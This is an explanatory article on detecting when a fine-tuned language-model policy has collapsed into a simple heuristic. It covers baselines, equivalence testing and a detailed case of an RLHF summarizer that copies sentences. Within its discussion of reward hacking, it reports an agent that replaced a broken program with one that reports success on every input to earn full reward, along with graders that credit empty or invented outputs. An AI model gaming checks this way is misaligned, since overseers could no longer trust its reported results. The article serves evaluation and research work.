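# Detecting when a fine-tuned policy has collapsed into a simple heuristic

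## What it means for a fine-tuned policy to collapse into a heuristic

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. It produces an output, such as an answer, a summary or a program, by drawing one piece after another. Researchers often treat the model as a *policy*, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that maps each input to a probability distribution over outputs. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a particular task. The *starting model* is the model just before the fine-tuning in question.

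A fine-tuned policy can score well while doing very little of its task. A model trained to summarize news may copy the opening sentences of every article, and many of the copies will pass as decent summaries because reporters put the main facts first. A model trained to answer questions may mostly have learned to write longer answers. Each of these behaviors is a *heuristic*, a simple fixed rule that produces outputs without doing the intended task. Detecting this collapse requires some idea of what fine-tuning rewards.

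### How fine-tuning rewards outputs

In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's parameters to make example outputs more probable given their paired inputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own outputs, called *rollouts*. Each rollout receives a numerical reward, and training raises the probability of those with above-average rewards.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model, the *reward model*, which developers train to predict which outputs people prefer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers an input x with four outputs and asked for the best one. They fitted a function r(x, y), where y is an output, so that the predicted chance of a labeler choosing a given output was e^r for that output divided by the sum of e^r over all four. Once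 fitted, r can score any output without a human. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, a program that checks the output. A correct answer earns a fixed reward and anything else earns zero.

Both kinds of training commonly maximize the same quantity:

expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

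The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty*. It is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each output than the starting model did. An output whose probability has risen tenfold contributes about 2.3β to the weighted penalty. Ziegler and colleagues included the penalty to keep outputs varied and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the objective as a proxy reward with a distance-based regularizer. The reward is a proxy because it stands in for what the developers want. The formula does not specify how the policy should obtain that reward.

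### Four claims about a policy and a heuristic

A policy has *collapsed into a heuristic* when its outputs on most inputs match the heuristic's and change only when the heuristic's output changes. People who suspect collapse often assume that one of the following claims establishes the others.

- The policy scores no better than the heuristic. If the two scores agree within a margin fixed in advance, there is *score parity*.
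- The policy's outputs are the heuristic's outputs. The share of inputs on which they are the same, or nearly so, is the *output match*.
- The policy responds only to what the heuristic responds to. A change to any other part of the input leaves its output as it was.
- The heuristic accounts for the policy's gain over the starting model. The *share of gain reproduced* is the heuristic's improvement over the starting model divided by the policy's improvement over it.

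Score parity is the easiest of these to establish, but it proves the least. For example, a heuristic that always picks the longest option and a fine-tuned policy could both score 60% on a test of 100 multiple-choice questions, with the heuristic right on questions 1 to 60 and the policy right on questions 41 to 100. They would give the same answer only on questions 41 to 60, so their output match would be 20%. If they were instead right on the same 60 questions and gave the same wrong answers on the rest, their output match would be 100%, and both would still score 60%.

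A trained policy can match a heuristic's accuracy while behaving differently. In *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), an access-control program allows or blocks a request, and a model must name a set of facts about the request that forces the decision, with none superfluous. The model has thirty turns in which to try altered requests or ask whether a set of facts is sufficient. A heuristic that changes one fact at a time and cites those that flip the decision was exactly right on 52% of 64 test cases. A small model trained on records of larger models solving the task was exactly right on 53%. But the heuristic only tried altered requests and cited, on average, about one fact fewer than the smallest correct set, while the trained model used most of its turns on sufficiency checks and cited about one fact too many. *EASE-KV* (2026), which trained a policy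 to allocate memory, likewise reports 75.5% accuracy for the policy and 75.0% for a fixed rule. A second policy, trained from scratch, reached 73.5% with a quite different dominant action.

Matching outputs are stronger evidence of collapse, but a policy that performs the full task can also match the heuristic. If the first sentence of every test article is its best summary, a competent extractive summarizer and a program that copies the first sentence will always agree. Their outputs will differ only when someone moves the key sentence to the end. A policy might also collapse without matching the heuristic's outputs. If it paraphrases the first sentence and ignores the rest of the article, its wording never matches the heuristic's, but it depends on the input in the same way.

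The gain over the starting model measures what fine-tuning added. If the starting model scores 40, the policy 60 and the heuristic 55, the heuristic reproduces 15 of the 20 points gained, or 75%. The policy may still have gained its points in a different way from the heuristic. A policy can also match a heuristic perfectly when the starting model already did, in which case the collapse is real but this round of fine-tuning did not cause it.

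As defined here, a fine-tuned policy has collapsed into a heuristic only if its outputs match the heuristic's and depend on the input in the same way. Similar scores, or a heuristic that reproduces much of the gain from fine-tuning, are reasons to check for collapse.

### Why training settles on a heuristic

The usual explanation for collapse is that a heuristic is easy to find and reliably earns reward, so training reinforces it before the policy has sampled a rarer, better strategy often enough to learn it. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the AI alignment research group Geodesic, gives the arithmetic for a policy that chooses among a few strategies. Each strategy has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. A training step changes the score by an amount proportional to the strategy's *advantage* (its reward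 minus the policy's current average reward) times the probability of sampling it.

As an invented example, suppose copying the input always earns 0.6, solving the task earns 1 and a failed attempt earns 0. The starting model copies 20% of the time, solves 1% of the time and otherwise fails, so its average reward is 0.13. Solving has the larger advantage (0.87, against 0.47 for copying), but the policy samples copying twenty times as often, so training raises the score for copying about eleven times as fast. Now suppose copying reaches 60% with solving still at 1%. Solving has almost three times the advantage of copying, but the probability of solving still falls at the next step, because the score for copying is growing faster and the probabilities have to add up to one. The average reward keeps rising.

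Sampling makes this worse. If the policy solves an input 1% of the time, a training step that draws sixteen rollouts for that input has about a 15% chance of including a solution. If it solves the input 0.1% of the time, the chance is under 2%. When all sixteen rollouts are copies, they earn equal rewards, so methods that compare rollouts on the same input, such as the widely used GRPO, have no difference to learn from.

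In Geodesic's model, exact training eventually reaches the highest-reward strategy, though Geodesic cautions that toy models don't prove anything about language models. Reaching that strategy may also take a very long time. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Under a basic policy-gradient method, expected reward rises while the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. They proved this for exact gradients, with no sampling noise, and for every strength of KL penalty. This is an existence proof on a tiny problem, so it doesn't show how often real training runs behave this way.

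Experiments support the part of this explanation that concerns rarity. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained policies to find shortest paths through mazes, starting with models that succeeded between about 1% and 0.01% of the time. Unsuccessful attempts earned partial reward for ending nearer the goal. Standard methods that maximize expected reward learned well when they started with the better models but failed to learn reliably when they started with the worst ones. A method that gives extra weight to rare high rewards did better with the worst models, which suggests that the good strategy was learnable but the standard methods sampled it too rarely to learn it.

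The KL penalty can push a policy toward a heuristic when the starting model already uses that heuristic fairly often. In the invented example, the penalty is β × ln 5, or 1.6β, for a policy that always copies and β × ln 100, or 4.6β, for one that always solves. For any β above about 0.13, always copying has the higher objective, even though solving gets more reward.

Once a policy puts nearly all its probability on a heuristic, further training does little to change it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) studied policies that could succeed, fail, or take a safe fallback for a smaller reward. In the worst case, the policy always took the fallback and made no progress on the task. The paper attributes this to the gradient, which shrinks in proportion to the probability of the other outcomes.

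A heuristic can also earn as much reward as the real solution. In that case, Geodesic's model predicts that whichever starts out more probable will come to dominate, because the two have equal advantages and differ only in how often they are sampled. A habit can also spread without causing reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small tabular policy with a fixed reward function and varied only how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with the rewarded quality of an action. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became less common.

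Some policies degenerate into behavior that earns no reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model, trained to fix bugs in whole code repositories, whose outputs shrank to four tokens (short pieces of text). The model had almost never sampled a successful fix, and its four-token outputs earned nothing either, so the account above, which depends on a modest reward, does not cover this case.

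### Reward hacking, mode collapse and shortcut learning

Three better-known failures overlap with collapse into a heuristic, and a finding of one is easily reported as another.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward hacking" when optimization moves a policy toward outputs that maximize the measured reward but do worse by the intended one. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a case that is both a reward hack and a trivial rule. The task was to reimplement a program that compares software version numbers, but the supplied program was broken and reported success on every comparison the agent tried. The agent noticed this and wrote a replacement that reports success whatever the input. It received full reward because the verifier only compared the replacement with the broken original. A policy can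 also collapse without reward hacking. When Ramasubramanian and colleagues rewarded a model for speeding up programs, standard training produced a policy that returned the programs unchanged, and the reward correctly recorded no speed-up.

Mode collapse is a loss of diversity. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the fine-tuned model as converging on a limited set of solutions to a problem and neglecting other valid ones. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if the reward goes to whichever answer is most common among the policy's own samples, training drives the probability of the initially most probable answer toward 1, whether or not it is correct. The policy has then both lost its diversity and collapsed into a heuristic, because the rule "give the starting model's most probable answer" describes it completely.

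A policy can lose diversity without collapsing into a heuristic. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) found that RLVR on mathematics concentrated on a single solution strategy, and that accuracy fell abruptly late in training. Until then, the policy was still solving problems with that strategy. High diversity also does not rule out collapse into a heuristic. A policy that pads every answer may word the padding differently each time, and in *template collapse* the reasoning varies from sample to sample without depending on the input.

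Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but has no real connection to it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted the correct answers to mathematics problems in the prompts, disguised as problem ID numbers. The trained model learned to copy the number and failed when the number was wrong, so the shortcut was also the heuristic. A policy that simply writes longer answers follows a heuristic without using any cue in its input. Any shortcut in that case is in the reward model, which may score outputs by spurious features that accompany quality, as *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) notes. A shortcut can also be too intricate to count as a simple rule. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that supervised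 fine-tuning on planning problems introduces solutions based on spurious co-occurrence, and a large collection of learned associations is hard to write down as one heuristic.

### When the simple rule is a good one

A policy can follow a simple rule without failing. The summarizer in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) mostly copied sentences, and it was also the most accurate of the versions OpenAI checked. Whether this copying counts as failure depends on whether the developers wanted accuracy or a summary in new words.

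In a sharper case from Arunkumar and colleagues, a model learned a fixed schedule of checks that nearly solved the task on the inputs it came from but was a poor heuristic on others. They trained another copy of their small model on 2,000 records of a fixed algorithm, which starts from all ten facts about a request and drops each fact that the decision does not need. The trained model reproduced the algorithm's pattern of ten checks, one per fact, and was exactly right 92% of the time, compared with 53% for the model that had learned from larger models. On three other access-control programs, its answers were still sufficient 94% of the time but free of superfluous facts only 48% of the time. Models taught this way kept making ten checks even when the request had only three facts.

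## Choosing the baselines and comparing scores with them

A test for collapse has to check for a specific heuristic. A *heuristic baseline* is a program or model that applies one heuristic to every input and is scored by the same grader as the policy. If none of the baselines uses the heuristic that the policy follows, the policy may outscore them all and appear not to have collapsed.

### Finding candidate heuristics

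Training can reinforce only what the grader measures, so the search for baselines starts with the grader's checks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) describes the grader for τ-bench, a test in which agents serve airline and retail customers. The grader checks whether a database is in the right final state and, on some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain a required piece of text. It doesn't check whether the agent looked up the customer's booking. This description alone suggests two heuristics: changing nothing, and pasting the whole database into the reply.

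The next step is to read about 50 randomly chosen outputs from the policy beside their inputs and the starting model's outputs on the same inputs. The sample should be random because the highest-scoring outputs are the least likely to look odd. Fifty outputs are enough to notice a common pattern, since one that occurs in one output in ten has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once, but too few to measure its frequency well. If 40 of the 50 fit a rule, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%.

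The next step is to write and run a program of at most ten lines to see how high it can score with this grader. The ten-line limit is arbitrary, but it keeps the baseline so simple that nobody could claim it does the task.

### A catalogue of baselines

Most candidates belong to one of the families below.

| Baseline | How to build it | Collapse that it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | Return nothing, or end the task at once | The policy gives up or refuses, and the grader credits inaction |
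| Constant output | Return one fixed text for every input | The policy ignores its input |
| Copy of the input | Return the input unchanged, or repeat it | The policy changes or adds almost nothing |
| Lead-k | Return the first k sentences of the source | The summarizer copies openings |
| Random training answer | Return the answer to a training input drawn at random | The policy has learned the style and length of answers, but not their content |
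| Nearest training answer | Return the answer to the most similar training input | The policy recites answers from its training data |
| Longest of n samples | Draw n outputs from the starting model and keep the longest | The policy's gain comes from length |
| Majority answer | Return the commonest answer in the training data, or among n samples from the starting model | The policy guesses the usual answer, or has only become more consistent |
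| Partial input | Train or run a model with part of the input withheld | The policy relies on a cue in the part that remains |

Which of these baselines are worth running depends on the task. Lead-3 is a strong baseline for summarizing news articles, and for code repair, a program that returns the buggy code unchanged will pass every test that the bug doesn't affect. Common choices are the longest of eight samples for chat policies and a model that is given the choices without the question for multiple-choice tests.

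The two kinds of majority answer detect different things. If 70% of the correct answers in a yes-or-no test are "yes", a program that always answers "yes" scores 70%, and a policy that scores close to that may be doing the same. Taking the starting model's most common answer to each question, over many samples, is a much stronger baseline because it uses what the model can already do. A policy that only matches this baseline may have learned to give the starting model's usual answer every time, without solving any new problems.

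A partial-input baseline is a trained model, so it may not be simple. Its score shows how much reward a model can earn from only part of the input. The policy might still use the part that the baseline never saw.

A baseline can also be too weak to be informative. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier of users' requests with a keyword rule that scored exactly zero, and noted that the rule met the requirement for a control but provided almost no information.

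### ROUGE and the copied question

Long-form question answering provided an early demonstration of how well a trivial baseline can score. The usual measure there was ROUGE, a family of scores for how much wording an output shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the output gives precision. The score is usually the harmonic mean of the two, often multiplied by 100. For the reference "the cat sat on the mat" and the output "the cat lay on a mat", the longest shared sequence is "the cat on mat". That is four of the six words in each text, so ROUGE-L is about 67, regardless of whether the output is true.

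Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tried two trivial baselines on ELI5, a dataset of Reddit questions with paragraph-length answers. One repeated the question five times, because longer outputs tend to get higher ROUGE-L scores. The other returned the answer to a random training question. They compared both baselines with trained systems, including RAG and BART + DPR, which retrieve passages from Wikipedia and write an answer from them.

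| Answer | ROUGE-L, validation set | ROUGE-L, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Longest answer among the seven nearest training questions | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| System built by Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | not available |

Both trivial baselines beat RAG, and the repeated question also beat BART + DPR on the validation set. The longest nearby training answer beat both systems on both sets, probably because at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data.

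BART without retrieval scored 20.6 on the test set, above the trivial baselines, and Krishna and colleagues' system scored higher still. But ROUGE-L also ranked that system above the longest human answer, while people comparing the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time. A question repeated five times scored about the same as a paragraph from RAG but looks nothing like it, which suggests that ROUGE-L doesn't separate answers from non-answers, not that RAG had collapsed into repeating questions. When a heuristic ties with a policy, either the policy or the metric may be at fault, and reading a few outputs from each usually shows which.

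### Agents that do nothing

The same problem occurs in tests of agents, which act over many steps and are often graded on the state in which they leave a system. Zhu and colleagues tested two heuristics based on how τ-bench grades tasks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that output all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench appeared, had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

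The do-nothing agent succeeded because some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow customers to change. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing does. The data-dumping agent passed a few more tasks where the grader only checked whether the reply contained a short piece of text.

τ-bench also reports the chance that an agent passes a task on all of k attempts, as a measure of reliability. The do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks for every k, because it behaves identically each time. An agent that passes some tasks only some of the time scores lower as k rises. A policy that had collapsed into inaction would therefore look better on the stricter measure. It helps to report scores separately for the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes and those that it fails, since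 only the latter require the policy to act.

Other graders have had similar faults. Grynets and colleagues tested an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, and found that an empty translation outscored it on every headline metric they had published until then. One metric compared the printed output of the original and translated code, and gave two empty outputs a similarity of 1.0. The original code printed nothing in 11 of the first 20 cases. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task where the harness, the software that runs and scores the agent, gave full marks for a summary the agent never wrote, even though the harness's own validity check had rejected the submission.

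A script can also score nearly as high as strong models when the harness does the agent's work. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Two frontier models scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. The grader compared the number of submitted records with the number the submission claimed to contain. On a scale from 0 to 1, an empty data file with a tidy log earned 0.648, and a file of invented records earned 0.987, the same score as the correct records.

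Zhang and colleagues then left those steps to the models and graded submissions against the true records. Scores for eight models that had been indistinguishable now ranged from 0 to 0.974. The test, rather than a collapse in the models, had caused their original tie with the script.

Grynets and colleagues now accept a headline metric only if an agent that does nothing scores below a reference agent. They check this before optimizing anything against the metric. Newer benchmarks can pass this check. In *MultiVerse* (2026), an agent that gives one fixed, uninformative reply and stops succeeds on none of 397 tasks.

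### Making the comparison fair

Once a metric passes that check, differences in how the policy and the baseline are evaluated can still decide the result. *What Broke & Why* requires the trained model and the model it is compared with to go through the identical evaluation, with the same prompts, sampling settings, answer extraction and number of inputs. It reports that a 14-billion-parameter model led by 16.7 points when it always chose the most probable next token, but trailed by 23.6 points when it could reason before answering. Answer extraction matters as much. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that picks out the final answer from a model's text, and measured accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

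A heuristic baseline should work under the same limits as the policy. If the policy receives only the first 2,000 words of a document, the baseline should too. If the policy must answer in 100 words, lead-3 must also stop at 100 words, or the comparison will partly measure length. Human or model judges should see the two outputs in random order, without formatting that reveals which is which.

The policy and the baseline should also get the same number of graded attempts per input. If the policy's reported score is its best of eight, for example, the baseline should get eight attempts too. The longest-of-n baseline deliberately draws more samples than the policy, to imitate what training might have achieved by favoring length, but it submits only the longest one for grading. Its score means little unless n is reported with it.

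Many baselines have a setting, such as k in lead-k, a target length or the wording of a constant output. The developers should choose it on held-out inputs and then run the baseline once on the test set. A badly chosen k makes the heuristic look weaker than it is, which hides collapse. Tuning on the test set, or running many baselines there and reporting the best, makes the heuristic look stronger than it is. If ten unrelated baselines each have a true score of 50%, the best of them will score about 58% on average in a test of 100 inputs. Selecting among checkpoints of a policy can inflate its score in the same way. In What Broke & Why, a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions scored 55.6% on 500.

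The starting model belongs in every comparison, with the best prompt the developers can find for it. *PostTrainBench* (2026) asked AI agents to fine-tune small base models by themselves. In its March 2026 results, almost all of the fine-tuned models scored below 25% on GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions where random guessing earns 25%. No agent consistently beat the original base models when those had a few worked examples in the prompt. A results table needs both the guessing rate and the starting model's score to show these failures.

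### Testing for score parity

Suppose judges compare a policy's output with a heuristic's on 1,000 inputs and prefer the policy's on 490, a win rate of 49%. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent inputs is √(p(1 − p)/n). As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

49% ± 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) = 49% ± 3.1 points

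The interval runs from about 45.9% to 52.1%. If the developers decided beforehand to count any win rate between 45% and 55% as parity, the whole interval lies inside their margin, and they can report score parity.

If there were only 100 inputs and the policy won 49, the interval would run from about 39% to 59%. It includes 50%, so an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference. But it also includes win rates of 40% and 58%, which most people would call clearly different from 50%. The test starts by assuming that the policy and the baseline are equal, and a small sample rarely gives enough evidence to reject that assumption. "No significant difference" can therefore simply mean that the developers didn't collect much data.

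An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. It usually consists of *two one-sided tests*. In the example, one must rule out a true win rate of 45% or less, and the other must rule out 55% or more. Singh notes that, at the 5% level, this amounts to requiring a 90% interval to fall inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on one side. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter rule that the whole 95% interval must fit. With 490 wins in 1,000, the 90% interval is 46.4% to 51.6% and the 95% interval is 45.9% to 52.1%, so the example passes under either rule.

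A test can be too small to establish parity even when it exists, so the sample size is worth checking in advance. If the policy and the heuristic really are equal, 1,000 inputs will put the 90% interval inside this margin about 87% of the time. With 500 inputs, that falls to about 45%, and a failure to establish parity would be very weak evidence that the two differ.

Two scores can also differ significantly and still be equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on logic puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically significant gaps between the two languages for four models. No gap was larger than 4.8 points and the equivalence margin was 10 points, so each model's scores in the two languages still counted as equivalent.

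The conclusion therefore depends on the margin, which has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. For a test of collapse, the margin also has to be well below the gain from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised a score by four points, a five-point margin could make the starting model count as equivalent to the policy too.

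When the grader scores each output separately, the comparison should use the difference between the policy's and the baseline's scores on each input. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n, where n is the number of inputs. If outputs are scored as right or wrong and the two totals are close, this is about √(d/n), where d is the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two is right.

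In the earlier example, a policy and a heuristic both score 60% on 100 questions. In the version where their answers mostly differ, exactly one of them is right on 80 questions, so the standard error is 8.9 points and the 90% interval for the difference is about −15 to +15. That interval is far too wide to establish parity, despite the identical scores. In the version where they give the same answers, d is zero, though with only 100 questions the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3%. Establishing parity therefore takes far fewer questions when the policy behaves like the heuristic.

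Models with equal scores often get different questions right, even when one is a compressed version of the other. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

Ties and related inputs can distort these intervals. Judges will often declare ties when a policy copies the heuristic's output. If each tie counts as half a win, the formula for a proportion gives an interval that is too wide, so it is better to use the standard deviation of the actual scores. Related inputs, such as several questions about the same passage, are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the interval too narrow. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. The same problem can also occur with summaries of near-identical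 news stories or bugs from a single code repository.

### Variation between training runs

These intervals describe one trained model. They are enough to decide whether to deploy that model, but not to tell whether the same training would collapse again. A claim about a training method requires several runs with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the training data.

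What Broke & Why gives the number of runs needed for each of two methods in order to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ:

n ≈ 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the final score between seeds. In that book's experiments σ was about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point difference takes 44 and a 2-point difference takes about 100. A heuristic like lead-3 is a fixed program with no training seeds, so the factor of 2 drops out. Comparing a training method with it takes about 8, 22 or 49 runs, which is still more than most budgets allow.

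The right σ varies a lot between setups, so one borrowed from someone else's experiments is not much use. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained the same 35-billion-parameter starting model three times with reinforcement learning and got success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of 1 point. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which also fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, found that changing the seed mattered more than any of its changes to the data or the training recipe. It estimated that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method.

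The runs also need to be inspected individually, since some may collapse while others don't. If a heuristic scores 55 and three runs score 55, 55 and 70, two of the runs probably collapsed and one didn't. The three runs' average of 60 would instead suggest a modest improvement over the heuristic.

### The share of gain reproduced

Unlike parity, the share of gain reproduced also takes the starting model's score into account:

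share of gain reproduced = (heuristic − start) / (policy − start)

The share is 0 if the heuristic scores the same as the starting model and 1 if it scores the same as the policy. If fine-tuning helped, the share is above 1 when the heuristic beats the policy and negative when the heuristic does worse than the starting model. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses a similar formula to show how much of the task a system can do, rescaling each score so that a set of uninformative answers gets 0 and a perfect set gets 1. The share of gain compares the heuristic with the policy rather than with a perfect score, so it can be high even when the policy does the task badly.

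The formula is unreliable when the gain is small. What Broke & Why reports a trained model that scored 90.5% on math problems, against 89.5% for its starting model, with a standard error of about 3 points for the difference. A heuristic that scored 90% would appear to reproduce half of the gain. But the true gain could be anywhere from about −5 to +7 points, so the share is close to meaningless. The share is worth reporting only when the interval for the policy's gain excludes zero, and it should have its own interval. One way to compute that interval is to resample the test inputs with replacement a few thousand times, recompute all three scores each time, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the shares.

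A metric that can't distinguish good outputs from bad ones gives a precise but wrong figure for the share of the gain that a baseline reproduces. In the trade-records test, suppose a starting model submits an empty file with a tidy log and scores 0.648, while the fine-tuned policy submits the correct records and scores 0.987. A program that invents records also scores 0.987, so it appears to reproduce 100% of the gain. Against the true records, the empty file and the invented records both score 0 and the policy scores 1, so the program reproduces none of the gain.

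## Measuring copying in summarization

Summarization is a good place to apply these comparisons because copying is easy to count and lead-k, which copies the first k sentences, is a strong baseline. In the original example, from 2019, labelers preferred Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer to human-written summaries by a wide margin, but they preferred lead-3 to both.

### A summarizer that lost to lead-3

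The team started with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and trained two policies. One was trained on CNN/Daily Mail, which pairs news articles with bullet-point highlights from the news sites, and the other on TL;DR, which pairs Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. For each policy, labelers made 60,000 choices, each time picking one of four summaries. Training did not use the reference summaries. As the policy changed, labelers judged its new outputs, and the team repeatedly retrained the reward model on all the choices collected so far.

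For the final evaluation, three labelers compared two summaries for each of 1,024 inputs per dataset, and a majority vote decided the winner. Lead-3 had to stay within the policy's length limit, so its summaries sometimes had only two sentences.

| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Policy preferred to starting model | 96% (95–97) | 91% (89–93) |
| Policy preferred to human reference | 96% (95–97) | 84% (82–86) |
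| Lead-3 preferred to human reference | 97% (96–98) | 89% (87–91) |
| Policy preferred to lead-3 | 45% (42–48) | 40% (37–43) |

The ranges are 95% intervals, calculated with the formula for win rates. Both intervals in the last row lie below 50%, and neither fits inside a parity margin of 45% to 55%. The policy did worse than the heuristic, which is at least as good a reason to suspect collapse as parity would be.

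ROUGE scores on news show the same pattern. On CNN/Daily Mail, the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 20.6 for the starting model, 28.7 for the policy and 31.6 for lead-3, so lead-3's gain over the starting model was about 135% of the policy's. On TL;DR the policy gained only 0.7 points, too little for this percentage to mean much.

The intervals leave out two other uncertainties. They describe a single trained policy per dataset, and Ziegler and colleagues had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they considered the largest source of variance. On TL;DR, the policy trained on 60,000 choices beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which suggests that this variation was large. The intervals also don't account for errors in the labelers' judgment. The same labeling service supplied both the training choices and the final verdicts, so if its labelers shared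 a bad habit, adding more articles would have narrowed the intervals without correcting for it.

### What the policy copied, and from where

You can't tell from win rates what the policy was doing, so Ziegler and colleagues also compared its outputs with the source texts. Their first measure was the share of novel n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words that appear nowhere in the source. Suppose the source is "the old bridge closed on Tuesday" and the summary is "the bridge closed on Monday". One of the summary's five single words is novel, and so are two of its three three-word runs ("the bridge closed" and "closed on Monday"). Longer runs are better for detecting copying, because any summary has to reuse some of the source's words.

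The strictest version of this measure counts only sentences copied whole. Each cell in the table below gives the figure for TL;DR, then for CNN/Daily Mail.

| System | Sentences copied whole | Summaries that open with the source's first three words | The same, for sources with a preamble | Accurate summaries, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4%, 8% | 1.3%, 10.4% | 0%, 1.0% | 6, 6 |
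| Policy (RL only) | 71%, 98% | 28.3%, 77.6% | 0.2%, 1.4% | 26, 29 |
| Supervised training only | 3%, 16% | 1.5%, 9.4% | 0%, 0% | 8, 19 |
| Supervised training, then RL | 6%, 30% | 7.9%, 16.6% | 0%, 0% | 11, 20 |
| Human reference | 1%, 3% | 0.6%, 5.1% | 0%, 0% | – |

Almost every sentence in the news policy's output was copied directly from the article. A model that had supervised training on the reference summaries before reinforcement learning copied far less, and its labelers came from the same service.

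To find where the copied text came from, the team identified the longest sequence of word pairs that appears in the same order in both the source and the summary, with gaps allowed. They plotted its position for 256 random inputs per dataset. The policies copied from various parts of the source, whereas lead-3 always copies from the top.

The first-three-words column gives an upper bound on how often the policy's output matched lead-3. Any summary identical to lead-3 must begin with the source's first three words, so at most 28% of the policy's summaries matched on TL;DR and 78% on CNN/Daily Mail. The actual rates may have been much lower, since a summary can copy the first sentence and then skip ahead.

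The fourth column reports a *preamble test*, which uses inputs where copying the opening would be a poor strategy. For TL;DR, these were the 3,762 posts (of 30,000) that began with "hi", "hello", "hey", "ok", "okay" or "so". For CNN/Daily Mail, they were the 297 articles (of 13,368) with a colon in the first three words, such as one beginning "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown". The policies almost never copied these openings. On the remaining inputs, they copied the opening words about 32% and 79% of the time, respectively (calculated from the same figures).

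The policy had therefore collapsed into copying, almost completely on news and less so on Reddit posts. It had not collapsed into lead-3, because lead-3 would have copied every preamble.

Training may not have taught the policy to recognize preambles. Ziegler and colleagues caution that the starting model also skipped them, so they couldn't establish that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copying. A reward for copying any sentence could produce the same figures if the policy inherited its choice of sentences from the starting model. The test also doesn't rule out that the policy follows a slightly longer rule, so the natural next baseline is lead-3 with the preamble removed, which still fits in ten lines of code.

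### Extractive coverage and density

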